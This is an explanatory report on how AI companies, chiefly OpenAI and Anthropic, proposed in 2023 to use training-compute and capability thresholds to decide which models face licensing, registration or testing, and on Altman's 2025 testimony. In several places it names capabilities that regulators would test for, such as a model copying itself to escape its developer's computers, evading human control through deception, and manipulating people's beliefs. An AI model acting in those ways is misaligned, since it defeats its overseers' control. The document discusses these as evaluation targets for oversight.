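# What frontier AI developers said in 2023 about using training compute to decide which models to regulate

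## How a law can say which AI models it covers

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. In 2023, governments in the United States and Europe began using it to decide which models should face special rules. The amount of training compute above which a rule applies is called a compute threshold. The companies building the largest models had views on where to set that threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, IBM and Meta expressed theirs in testimony to the US Congress, written comments to agencies or pledges at the White House. Some critics suspected regulatory capture, in which regulation favors the interests of the firms it covers.

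In the 2023 documents, a foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks; the usual example is OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. A frontier model is a foundation model that matches or surpasses the best existing ones. Definitions differ on whether matching them is enough, and the difference matters a good deal. A rule may require licensing (government permission before training or release) or only registration (telling the government, without needing its permission). Which models a rule covers is a separate question from what it requires of them, though the answers affect each other. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that, all else equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold.

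### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures how fast a chip runs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled, so FLOP/s would be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip that can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, and a training run of 10^26 operations would take 50,000 of them more than ten weeks. Real runs would take longer because they never reach that speed.

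For a language model, two numbers are enough for a decent estimate: how many parameters it has (the values that training adjusts) and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it reads during training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the reasoning. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and that costs about twice as much again, another 4. So:

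training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI published both numbers for GPT-3, its 2020 model, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the sum is:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, which typically took less than 10% of the total compute in models of that generation. Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula includes only the active parameters.

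OpenAI did not publish these figures for GPT-4, so outsiders have to estimate its training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the speed of each chip, and the fraction of that speed the run achieved. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of AI models, estimates 2.1 × 10^25 operations this way, about 67 times the figure for GPT-3.

That figure is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, uses GPT-4 as an example of an estimate based on secondhand reporting. Epoch AI usually classes such estimates as "speculative", with a 90% range that extends a factor of 31 in either direction. Statements by the start-up Inflection allow a rough check. It reported 1.0 × 10^25 for its model Inflection-2, and later said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. If the newer model used at least as much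 compute as the older one, which Epoch AI assumes, GPT-4 used 2.5 × 10^25 or more. Inflection may have been guessing too, but about 2 × 10^25 seems reasonable.

The two lines that matter most here are 10^26, from the US executive order of October 2023, and 10^25, from the European Union's AI Act. Dividing each by 2.1 × 10^25 gives 4.8 and 0.48. The American line lies about five times above GPT-4, and the European line at about half of GPT-4's compute. (GPT-4's scale has since become routine. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts that number at what one site can manage each month.)

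What counts as training is also debatable. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, since the fine-tuning that follows usually adds about 1% to the total. The AI Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. This choice makes little difference to most totals. A bigger problem is that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would, yet they add little to the count of operations.

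### Why compute tracks capability, and why the link weakens

Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. The exponent they measured implies that ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on real tasks, so training compute gives a regulator some indication of a model's capability.

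Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Particular skills can appear abruptly as compute increases. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute is an imperfect predictor of loss, loss of capability, and capability of risk.

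Training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. The rate of reduction is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate of a factor of 3 per year, with anything from 2 to 6 possible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6, and *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from 3 to 60. If the factor is 2, a company matching GPT-4 twelve months later would need about 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the European threshold. At a factor of 3 it would need 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, and at 60 it would need little more than GPT-3 did.

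A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold on a schedule, but progress may be uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 72% of the measured efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) to a single change, the move from an older network design to the transformer that language models now use. If progress is that uneven, a fixed yearly reduction would be too fast in most years and far too slow in a few. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper written partly by staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, suggests tying the reduction to new models' benchmark scores, much as US law adjusts some sums of money for inflation.

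### Four ways to define coverage

A law can define the models it covers by training compute, by capability, by comparison with the best existing models (frontier-relative scope), or by how people use the model and how big its developer is. Three test cases show where these definitions cover different models.

- **The small model.** A start-up trains a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The start-up DatologyAI has one of this size, which *UberWeb* (2026) puts at 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a four-hundredth of GPT-4.
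- **The equal.** A second company builds a model exactly as capable as GPT-4.
- **The successor.** A leading laboratory trains a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

| How the rule defines coverage | Small model | Equal of GPT-4 | Tenfold successor | Usable before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | Out | Out | In | Yes |
| Compute above 10^25 | Out | In, unless better algorithms bring it under | In | Yes |
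| Has a listed dangerous capability | Probably out | In only if GPT-4 has the capability | Unknown until tested | No |
| More powerful than the best existing model | Out | Out | In, if it performs as hoped | Only as a forecast |
| Matches or exceeds the best existing model | Out | In | In, if it performs as hoped | Only as a forecast |
| Used for a listed purpose, such as hiring | In, if an employer uses it | Same | Same | Rarely |
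| Has a large number of users | Probably out | Depends on its popularity | Out until release | No |
| Comes from a large company | Out | Depends on the company | Almost certainly in | Yes |

**Compute** gives the clearest answers, and it spares small developers more or less automatically because operations cost money. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, on an optimistic assumption about chip rental. This protection weakens over time, since the computation a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years. In *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists raised a different concern, that a company might aim for the same performance while staying just under the threshold. Heim and Koessler's answer is that, with a given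 set of algorithms, less compute means a weaker model. That seems right, but it doesn't cover a company that has found better algorithms, or one that takes a published model from below the threshold and trains it further.

**Capability** is closest to what lawmakers care about. Anderljung and colleagues list examples of capabilities that would count as sufficiently dangerous, such as letting a non-expert design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons, or evading human control through deception. A rule based on such a list has a capability threshold. In July 2023 they thought no broadly capable model yet had such abilities, so on their assessment the model equal to GPT-4 would have been out. The small model is "probably out" rather than "out" because of distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. Distillation can pass on much of the larger model's ability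 using little compute, so a compute threshold would miss the resulting model.

**Frontier-relative scope** defines the models covered by comparing them with the most advanced ones, and small differences in wording change which models are included. The commitments that companies made at the White House in July 2023 covered models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this leaves out any model only as capable as GPT-4. The AI Act's definition includes such a model because it refers to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Under the White House wording, a company can match the leading model and never be covered, however dangerous that model is. Anderljung and colleagues describe another version, which covers only models more capable than the best one already shown to be safe. An advantage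 of this version is that it narrows as evidence of safety comes in. But someone has to judge which of two models will be more capable, and that judgment can be wrong if the smaller model has a better algorithm or better data.

Rules based on **use or size** would cover a different set of models. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, puts extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. An AI rule with a similar threshold would miss the successor before its release. A rule about hiring software would cover the small model once an employer used it to screen applicants, and Heim and Koessler think this is the right way to deal with bias and discrimination, regardless of compute. Company size is easy to check, but a rule based on it would cover every minor model from a large firm and could miss a capable one from a newcomer.

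The last column of the table matters because some of the proposed rules would apply to training itself. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a developer should be able to tell in advance whether a planned model falls under such a rule. A compute threshold allows this, because a run on tens of thousands of chips takes careful planning, and the developer can use the formula above to estimate compute from the plan. Company size is also known in advance. Nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that researchers still cannot reliably predict when particular abilities will appear. The number of users is known only after release.

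Frontier-relative scope falls in between, since a developer may intend to beat the best existing model and fail. *Frontier AI Regulation* reports that some of its authors preferred a frontier-relative definition anyway. It suggests that one way to make the definition usable is to cover any model trained with more compute than the systems already in use, which amounts to a compute threshold that changes as new systems come into use.

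The four can also be used in sequence. Heim and Koessler recommend first using compute to filter which models deserve a closer look, then testing capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs.

### Chronology, May to December 2023

- **May 4:** Vice President Kamala Harris meets the chief executives of leading AI companies at the White House.
- **May 16:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Christina Montgomery of IBM testify before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee.
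- **June 12:** Comments on AI accountability fall due at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department.
- **July 6:** Anderljung and colleagues publish *Frontier AI Regulation*.
- **July 21:** The White House announces voluntary commitments from seven companies, which Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection.
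- **July 25:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testifies before the same Senate subcommittee.
- **September 12:** Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testifies there. Eight more companies, IBM among them, join the voluntary commitments.
- **October 30:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- **November 1–2:** The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
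- **December 8:** Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reach political agreement on the AI Act.

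## What OpenAI asked for in 2023

Between May 16 and June 22, 2023, OpenAI set out its position in Senate testimony, a blog post, a comment to a federal agency and written answers to senators. It consistently supported licensing for very capable models but never said how many training operations should trigger the requirement. Its description of how a law should identify those models changed a good deal over the five weeks.

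### The Senate hearing of May 16

Sam Altman's opening statement cautiously said that the government "might consider" a mix of licensing and testing for models "above a threshold of capabilities", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) was even softer. It suggested "licensing or registration requirements", and a registration requirement would not have made developers get anyone's permission.

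Altman went further under questioning, answering yes when Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether the tools OpenAI was creating should need a license. He also agreed that an agency should be able to revoke it. When John Kennedy of Louisiana asked for specific rules, Altman proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", a set of tests for dangerous abilities, and independent audits. One of the tests would check whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.

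Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii said she could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. When she mentioned a viral fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest, Altman suggested requiring labels on generated images. Hirono replied that this didn't need a whole licensing scheme, and Altman agreed. He said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it for when developers approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he thought might take a long time to reach. OpenAI uses AGI to mean roughly a system that works at a human level in many fields.

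Jon Ossoff of Georgia then asked Altman to define what the law would regulate. Altman first said he wanted to protect smaller companies, open-source models and researchers working at a small scale. He said the "easiest" way to draw the line would be by the amount of compute that goes into a model, though he wasn't sure it was the best way. The threshold would have to change over time, and it might fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. He would "prefer" a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. Congress would decide on a list of abilities, and any model that had them would need a license.

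Ossoff asked Altman which abilities he meant. Altman asked to send a considered answer later, but named two when Ossoff pressed him. They were the ability to "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs" and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

The first of these, persuasion, is hard to reconcile with the rest of Altman's position. Earlier in the hearing he had told Josh Hawley of Missouri that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, had cited an unpublished study suggesting that language models with opinions change their users' views. Taken literally, a persuasion threshold would have covered GPT-4 and probably some weaker models too, the same models Altman had just told Hirono that licensing was not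 for. He may have meant a much higher level of persuasion, but then the law would need a way to measure it and a score at which licensing begins, and he offered neither. He was answering off the cuff, but his written answers in the published record don't contain the list he had offered Ossoff. They are addressed to four other senators.

Peter Welch of Vermont, who wanted a new agency, asked Altman what could go wrong with one. Altman worried first that it would slow American industry and let China or somebody else get ahead. He also worried that it would impose a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. He said the pressure "should be on us", on Google, and on the few other leading companies. He did not want to exempt everyone else completely, because "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model", but he did not say which rules small developers would have to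 follow.

Marcus agreed with all of that and also raised regulatory capture. He feared rules that changed nothing except that only big companies could afford to comply. A license that applies only to the leaders partly addresses this concern, because a start-up two years behind them would not need one, though a start-up trying to overtake them would.

Cory Booker of New Jersey raised a related worry that a few corporations would control the technology. Altman replied that only a small number of companies would have the resources to train the most advanced models. He saw danger in that but also a benefit, since a regulator would have fewer companies to watch closely. Altman had ranked compute second as a definition, but by his own account its cost determined which companies he wanted regulators to watch.

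### The superintelligence post

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote about systems more capable than AGI in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. It would oversee "any effort above a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold". Compute is again the fallback to capability. They also wrote that tracking compute and energy use could "go a long way" toward making such an authority workable. They suggested that companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of the scheme, and that individual countries could follow.

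The post said the scheme should leave companies and open-source projects free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The founders wrote that existing systems at the time had risks, but that these seemed "commensurate with other Internet technologies".

That comparison seems at odds with Altman's testimony at the May 16 hearing. When Richard Durbin of Illinois said he was not sure he was happy with how the government's hands-off treatment of online platforms had turned out, Altman replied, "Me, either." He also told Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, the subcommittee's chair, that independent audits of how accurate models are were "very important". The post and the testimony are compatible if he meant voluntary audits, or audits that inform the public without deciding whether a product may exist. Still, a senator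 who had heard him testify could reasonably have expected the post to support more oversight of existing models than it did.

### The June documents

The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, had asked for views on AI accountability in general, including audits and assessments. In its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted on June 12, OpenAI no longer treated compute as the second choice. It wrote that its current engineering approach "requires a unique scale of computing resources", and called this a "promising basis" for additional duties on "actors like us".

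This passage differs from what Altman told Ossoff in more than tone. It picks out developers instead of models. It is also in the present tense, so OpenAI as it was in June 2023 would have owed the extra duties, whatever its next model turned out to be able to do. But the comment doesn't list those duties, and it deals with licensing separately, as something for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". OpenAI proposed several measures for them:

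- **Registration** of training runs that a developer expects to produce a highly capable foundation model, so that policymakers can see what is coming.
- **A license** to create a model "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe". License holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art security.
- **Licensing of computing providers**, the companies whose data centers do the training, as a "powerful complementary tool for enforcement".

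OpenAI did not explain how the last of these would work. Presumably a licensed provider would have to refuse a very large training run to any developer without its own license. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for supercomputing, so the duty would have fallen on its largest investor. Altman had made a related point at the hearing, when he told Durbin that the chip supply chain and the limited number of suitable chips gave the United States a way to set international standards. The idea may also help explain why OpenAI came to give compute more weight, though this is a guess. A data center operator can measure how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but cannot know what the model will be able to do, so enforcement at this level needs a compute threshold even if the law is mainly meant to address capability.

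Ten days later, in written replies to the Senate, Altman (2023, *Questions for the Record*) repeated the support for licensing future models but left out the passage on computing resources and the licensing of providers. He told Kennedy that many questions remained open, including "precisely how to define such models" and how to avoid burdening smaller firms. He also made registration and disclosure, as well as licensing, depend on the comparison with models already shown to be safe, so the registration proposal was narrower than in the NTIA comment.

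So OpenAI had not settled on compute by the end of June. Its move away from a fixed list of dangerous abilities, which Altman had preferred in May, lasted longer. In both June documents, whether a model needed a license depended on how it compared with earlier models.

Altman's answers to Kennedy suggest where this comparison may have come from. Kennedy had asked for the specific tests a model must pass before release, which Altman had promised him at the hearing. Instead of a list, Altman sent the System Card for GPT-4, which describes that model's risks and OpenAI's attempts to reduce them, and explained how the company decided what to release. OpenAI set numerical targets for some risks, such as refusing a certain percentage of harmful requests, and for others judged whether its understanding of the risk had "converged".

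A safety board examined models likely to have "significantly greater and more novel capabilities" than those OpenAI had already deployed, often because they were trained with "significantly superior compute resources". Models comparable to existing ones did not go to the board, though they might still go through other tests. The license OpenAI proposed has much the same structure. It reserves heavy scrutiny for models that are a clear advance on earlier ones, and compute gives an early sign of which models those will be.

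### What the comparison meant for GPT-4

The scope of a rule about models "more capable than models previously shown to be safe" depends heavily on whether GPT-4 counts as having been shown to be safe. OpenAI does not say in its documents whether it does, or who would decide.

| Model | If GPT-4 counts as shown to be safe | If only weaker models count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 itself | No license | No license to create it, since it already exists |
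| Another company's equal of GPT-4 | No license | License |
| A slightly better model | License | License |
| A successor with ten times the compute | License, if the developer expects it to be better | License |

In the left-hand column, only models that exceed GPT-4 need a license, so OpenAI can keep selling GPT-4 and rivals can match it without one. In the right-hand column, OpenAI keeps its existing model but a rival needs permission to build an equivalent, which would be a considerable advantage for OpenAI. The company would therefore have had a commercial reason to want the stricter reading, at least until it trained a successor to GPT-4, though nothing in the documents shows that it did want it. A license to release models, which Altman had also mentioned in May, could have covered GPT-4 in the right-hand column, but such a rule would have to specify whether it applied to products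 already on sale.

The evidence that GPT-4 was safe was mixed. In his written testimony, Altman reported more than six months of evaluation before release, testing by outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave, and a refusal rate above 99% for content that OpenAI's policies disallow. He also acknowledged that the models could still produce disallowed or inaccurate material, and he claimed that the benefits of OpenAI's tools "vastly outweigh the risks", which is a weaker claim than that they are safe. Marcus told the senators that nobody could "remotely guarantee" that such systems were safe. A regulator could have judged GPT-4 safe or unsafe, depending on whether "safe" meant free of catastrophic abilities or free of serious everyday harm.

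The comparison has another weakness, even if everyone accepts GPT-4 as safe. Much of OpenAI's evidence concerned measures it took after the main training run: training the model to refuse requests, monitoring users and banning abusers. Another company could build a model with the same capabilities and take none of these measures. Under the June wording, that company would need no license, because its model would be no more capable than one already shown to be safe.

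Marcus gave an example of a related problem. Weeks after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT, outside developers built Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave such systems access to the internet and to source code. This changed what people could do with the underlying model without changing the model itself, so a license to create the model would come too early to address it.

The rule would at least cover fewer models as evidence of safety came in. The leading company would pay for each safety demonstration, and its smaller competitors would also benefit.

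The proposed license would have applied to any model likely to be even slightly more capable, whereas OpenAI's internal board reviewed models with "significantly" greater capabilities. Companies make frequent, small improvements to their models, so a regulator would have had to set a minimum difference or handle many applications for minor upgrades.

### The case for starting above existing models

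OpenAI's best argument is that a government can deal with some harms after they happen but not others. In the superintelligence post, the founders wrote that, given the possibility of existential risk, "we can't just be reactive". If a future model could cause a catastrophe, requiring permission in advance makes sense because punishing its developer afterward would be useless. But if GPT-4 makes a false statement, a court or consumer agency can act once someone has complained. OpenAI noted in its NTIA comment that existing law already applied to AI, with medicine, education and employment adapting their own rules. Requiring advance permission for both kinds of model would, in the founders' words, "water down" the attention on the more dangerous systems.

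Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. He wasn't defending the scope OpenAI proposed, but his warning is a practical reason to take it seriously. An agency with a few dozen good engineers might manage to examine a handful of frontier models a year, but it could not examine every chatbot.

One objection is that this scope left out everything OpenAI was then selling. Altman also told Hawley that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. The license would therefore have applied to none of OpenAI's models on the day he proposed it, unless some upgrade to GPT-4 counted.

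Other witnesses wanted a lower threshold or a different basis for regulation. Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, with a threshold based on audience size. If a company introduces something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". Such a rule would have covered ChatGPT's successors even if they were no more capable than GPT-4. He worried especially about medical advice, since these systems produce false information. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who favored regulating uses of AI over regulating models, told Welch that one peril was failing to hold companies accountable for "the harms that they're causing today".

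At the hearing, Altman also supported measures that would cover existing products: labels for generated content, a right for users to keep their data out of training, and clear responsibility for companies when their systems cause harm. When Hawley proposed letting injured people sue, Altman said that clearer laws on AI and consumer protection would "definitely" be a good thing. But he was far more definite about the license. On liability, he told Durbin that he didn't yet know the right answer, and in June he wrote mainly about finding a balance between strict and lax rules. In its NTIA comment, OpenAI offered voluntary commitments on testing, tracing the origin of content, and trust and safety for the period before new laws took effect. The objection therefore seems fair as a complaint about priorities, since OpenAI had a fairly developed proposal for future models but suggested much less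 for the one that millions of people were already using.

### Altman's return to the Senate in 2025

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified before a different committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by attacking President Biden's executive order. According to the transcript on Coconote, when asked how harmful it would be for America to copy the European Union with a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process", Altman said it would be "disastrous". Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasted this with his support for licensing two years earlier, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing a "notable shift in posture" for some industry leaders.

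The question was leading, and it was about a European-style process for AI in general, not a license limited to a few frontier models. Someone could consistently oppose that process and support such a license. But a license is a form of prior approval, so his answer is at least in tension with the scheme he proposed in 2023.

Altman's prepared statement, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), mentions neither licensing nor a threshold of any kind. It does say that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI "during President Trump's time in office", which means by January 2029. In 2023 Altman had told Hirono that the approach of AGI was the reason to have a license. That reason had become more urgent by his own timetable, which makes the absence of a license from his testimony harder to dismiss.

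The same statement undermines the compute threshold that Altman had offered Ossoff as the "easiest" option. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources yields roughly the same gain. He added that the gains had until recently come mainly from training, but that OpenAI had shown they could also come from inference compute, the computation a finished model does when it answers a question. A compute threshold counts only training, so a developer could keep a model under it and make up some of the difference by letting the model compute for longer on each answer.

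Altman still accepted some regulation. "Of course, there need to be some guardrails," he told Tim Sheehy of Montana. He also agreed with Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota that rules should depend on risk. Her bill concerned the riskiest applications of AI, so his answer was closer to IBM's 2023 position than to his own position that year. Maria Cantwell of Washington asked the four witnesses whether the country needed its standards agency, NIST, to set standards for AI. Altman said he didn't think so, though it could be helpful. The other three said yes.

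The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a changed political mood. That is plausible, though his argument was not new. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, reported that Altman warned at a hearing about the race with China that ill-considered rules could slow American AI. He had given Welch the same warning in 2023, naming it first among the dangers of a new agency, but at the time he thought the risk was worth managing in order to have the agency.

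After the hearing, Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked in writing whether OpenAI still maintained the commitments it had made at the White House in 2023. The company replied that it "continues to prioritize the safe, secure, and transparent development and use of AI technology", without saying whether it still maintained them. When Schatz asked about a later set of pledges, from an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI said it "remains committed to fulfilling" them.

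## What Anthropic asked for in 2023

In its June 2023 comment to the NTIA, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggested that developers register training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more before starting them. OpenAI had not given the NTIA a number. Anthropic also argued that rules based mainly on compute would cover the wrong models. It wanted compute to determine only who has to notify the government, and test results to determine which models are kept off the market.

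### The June comment, step by step

The main proposal in Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* runs roughly like this:

1. The government funds research into evaluations, which are systematic tests of what a model can do and what harm it might cause. Meanwhile, companies that deploy AI systems have to disclose their testing methods and results, confidentially where necessary.
2. Researchers use the improved evaluations to develop a "risk threshold", a capability threshold above which existing safety standards are probably not enough.
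3. Once the threshold exists, the law requires tests of all models against it.
4. If a model falls below the threshold, its developer can release it after a check that it meets existing standards.
5. If a model exceeds the threshold and its safeguards are inadequate, deployment halts and regulators step in. Release has to wait until there are suitable safeguards.

So a developer could still release a model with a dangerous capability if its safeguards were good enough.

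Anthropic separately proposed that developers register large training runs with their home governments. Before a run, the developer would submit details such as the model's size and type, the total compute, the expected completion date and a safety plan. The government would keep these details confidential. Anthropic wrote that the cutoff for registration needed more research, but that "a plausible bar for now would be 10^26 FLOP or higher". It used the same figure in an answer about when to audit models, saying that a run of that size could be "grounds for review" until better tests existed.

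The number was easy to miss because it appears in neither the summary that opens the comment nor *Charting a path to AI accountability*, the version on Anthropic's website. Both mention only "large" training runs. The number was also high enough that a company could have matched GPT-4 without registering anything. The executive order used the same number four months later, though the match alone doesn't show where the White House got it.

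### How this differs from a license based on size

Anthropic objected that compute thresholds "change rapidly as the state-of-the-art shifts" and that rules based mainly on compute would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. The table compares what Anthropic asked for with a simple license required for any training run above 10^26 FLOP. It assumes that the risk threshold already exists.

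| Model | License above 10^26 | Anthropic's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times GPT-4's compute, no dangerous abilities | Needs permission | Developer registers, tests and releases |
| Ten times GPT-4's compute, can help make a biological weapon, weak safeguards | Needs permission, which the agency may or may not refuse | Developer registers, and the test result halts deployment |
| Small model with the same dangerous ability, learned from a larger model's outputs | No license needed | No registration, but the test result halts deployment |
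| Equal of GPT-4, no dangerous abilities | No license needed | No registration; developer tests and releases |

The best argument for Anthropic's approach is that it can cover small models that are dangerous. Under it, a company that matched GPT-4 but skipped the safety work would also have to test its model, though it might not have needed a license under OpenAI's June proposal. Anthropic gave the example of a developer that adds or removes a classifier, a program that can screen a model's inputs or outputs. If the model then performed very differently on a capability test, it might need a new audit even without retraining.

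The scheme also has drawbacks. Unlike a license to train, registration doesn't let the government stop a training run, which matters if someone might steal a model before its release. Testing all models would also cover the small start-ups that a compute threshold would exempt. Anthropic wanted assessments to be "robust but lightweight" but didn't propose exempting small developers.

A more immediate difficulty, which Anthropic acknowledged, was that the risk threshold did not exist. It wrote that many people outside the AI labs thought evaluation was more mature than it was and assumed precise tests existed for the things policymakers cared about. One multiple-choice test of social bias had taken seven PhD students and a professor six months to build, and tests for catastrophic abilities are presumably harder to build.

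Anthropic gave examples of such tests. Altman had named persuasion without saying how to measure it, and Anthropic suggested checking how far a model could shift the beliefs of a diverse sample of people on a given topic. It also suggested testing whether a model could upload itself to the internet and earn money there. It did not say what score would count as failing.

If Congress had enacted everything in Anthropic's comment that summer, companies would have had to disclose their evaluations, and anyone planning a training run above 10^26 would have had to register it. Once enough qualified testers were available, outside experts would also have had to attack each advanced model before its release. The rule halting deployment would have had to wait until the science was ready. In the short term, much of the regulation would therefore have depended on the compute figure, which Anthropic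 called an imperfect proxy and which would have covered only models well beyond GPT-4.

### What Amodei told the Senate

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified on July 25, four days after the company joined the White House voluntary commitments. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) recommended a "testing and auditing regime" for "new and more powerful models". Developers would test models at regular checkpoints during training and again before release. The tests would focus first on misuse in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, but could also cover bias, privacy and copyright. In his spoken statement, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript, he added that third parties and the government's national security experts should do some of the testing.

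He did not mention 10^26 or any other compute threshold. His description of the scope was also somewhat imprecise. The regime was for "new and more powerful" models, yet he wrote that Congress could go beyond the voluntary commitments by "mandating these tests for all models" and requiring models to pass them before deployment. Most likely, he meant that every new model would take the tests and expected the more powerful ones to have trouble passing.

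This was a tough proposal, because a test that a model must pass before release works much like a license to release it. Amodei accepted that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this "may be a necessary outcome". When Senator Blumenthal asked about emergency shutdown requirements, Amodei described the ideal as "prior restraint", with tests catching dangers before they do harm. He also wanted a way to recall models, because he expected the tests to miss something at least once.

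Amodei's urgency came mostly from the risk of biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make one. They found that existing models could fill in some of the hard steps, but only "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei thought there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years. He deliberately kept his public account of the study general and offered to brief senators privately on the details, so anyone relying on the public record had to take the finding largely on trust.

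In his testimony, Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, and that chip speed doubled every one to two years. If training runs stay the same length, compute grows by a factor of about 2.8 to 10 a year. At that rate, training runs would grow from the size of GPT-4's to the 10^26 threshold in 8 to 18 months. On these figures, the registration requirement Anthropic had proposed in June would have begun to apply before the biological danger Amodei was predicting arrived.

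He said less about smaller developers, and only in an exchange about open-source models. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said there was room for open models "on the smaller and medium side", where the benefits might outweigh the risks. He put the uncontrolled release of large models in a different category, along with the obligations of the "much larger entities" that spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training. That suggests he wanted some duties to depend on scale. But he gave no cutoff, and he was discussing open release, which is only part of what his testing regime would cover.

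Written answers might have cleared this up. Blumenthal left the record open for two weeks so that senators could send questions, but the published volume's table of contents lists no written answers from the three witnesses. The Senate Judiciary Committee's volume for the September hearing lists some, including Brad Smith's for Microsoft.

### Effective compute and Anthropic's own tests

In September Anthropic applied a similar structure to itself in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which sorts models into AI Safety Levels by their dangerous capabilities. The policy placed Claude 2, Anthropic's newest model, at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at least half the time on a set of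 tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell short of what a model's level required. The promise to pause training went further than the June comment, which had asked the government to require only a halt to deployment.

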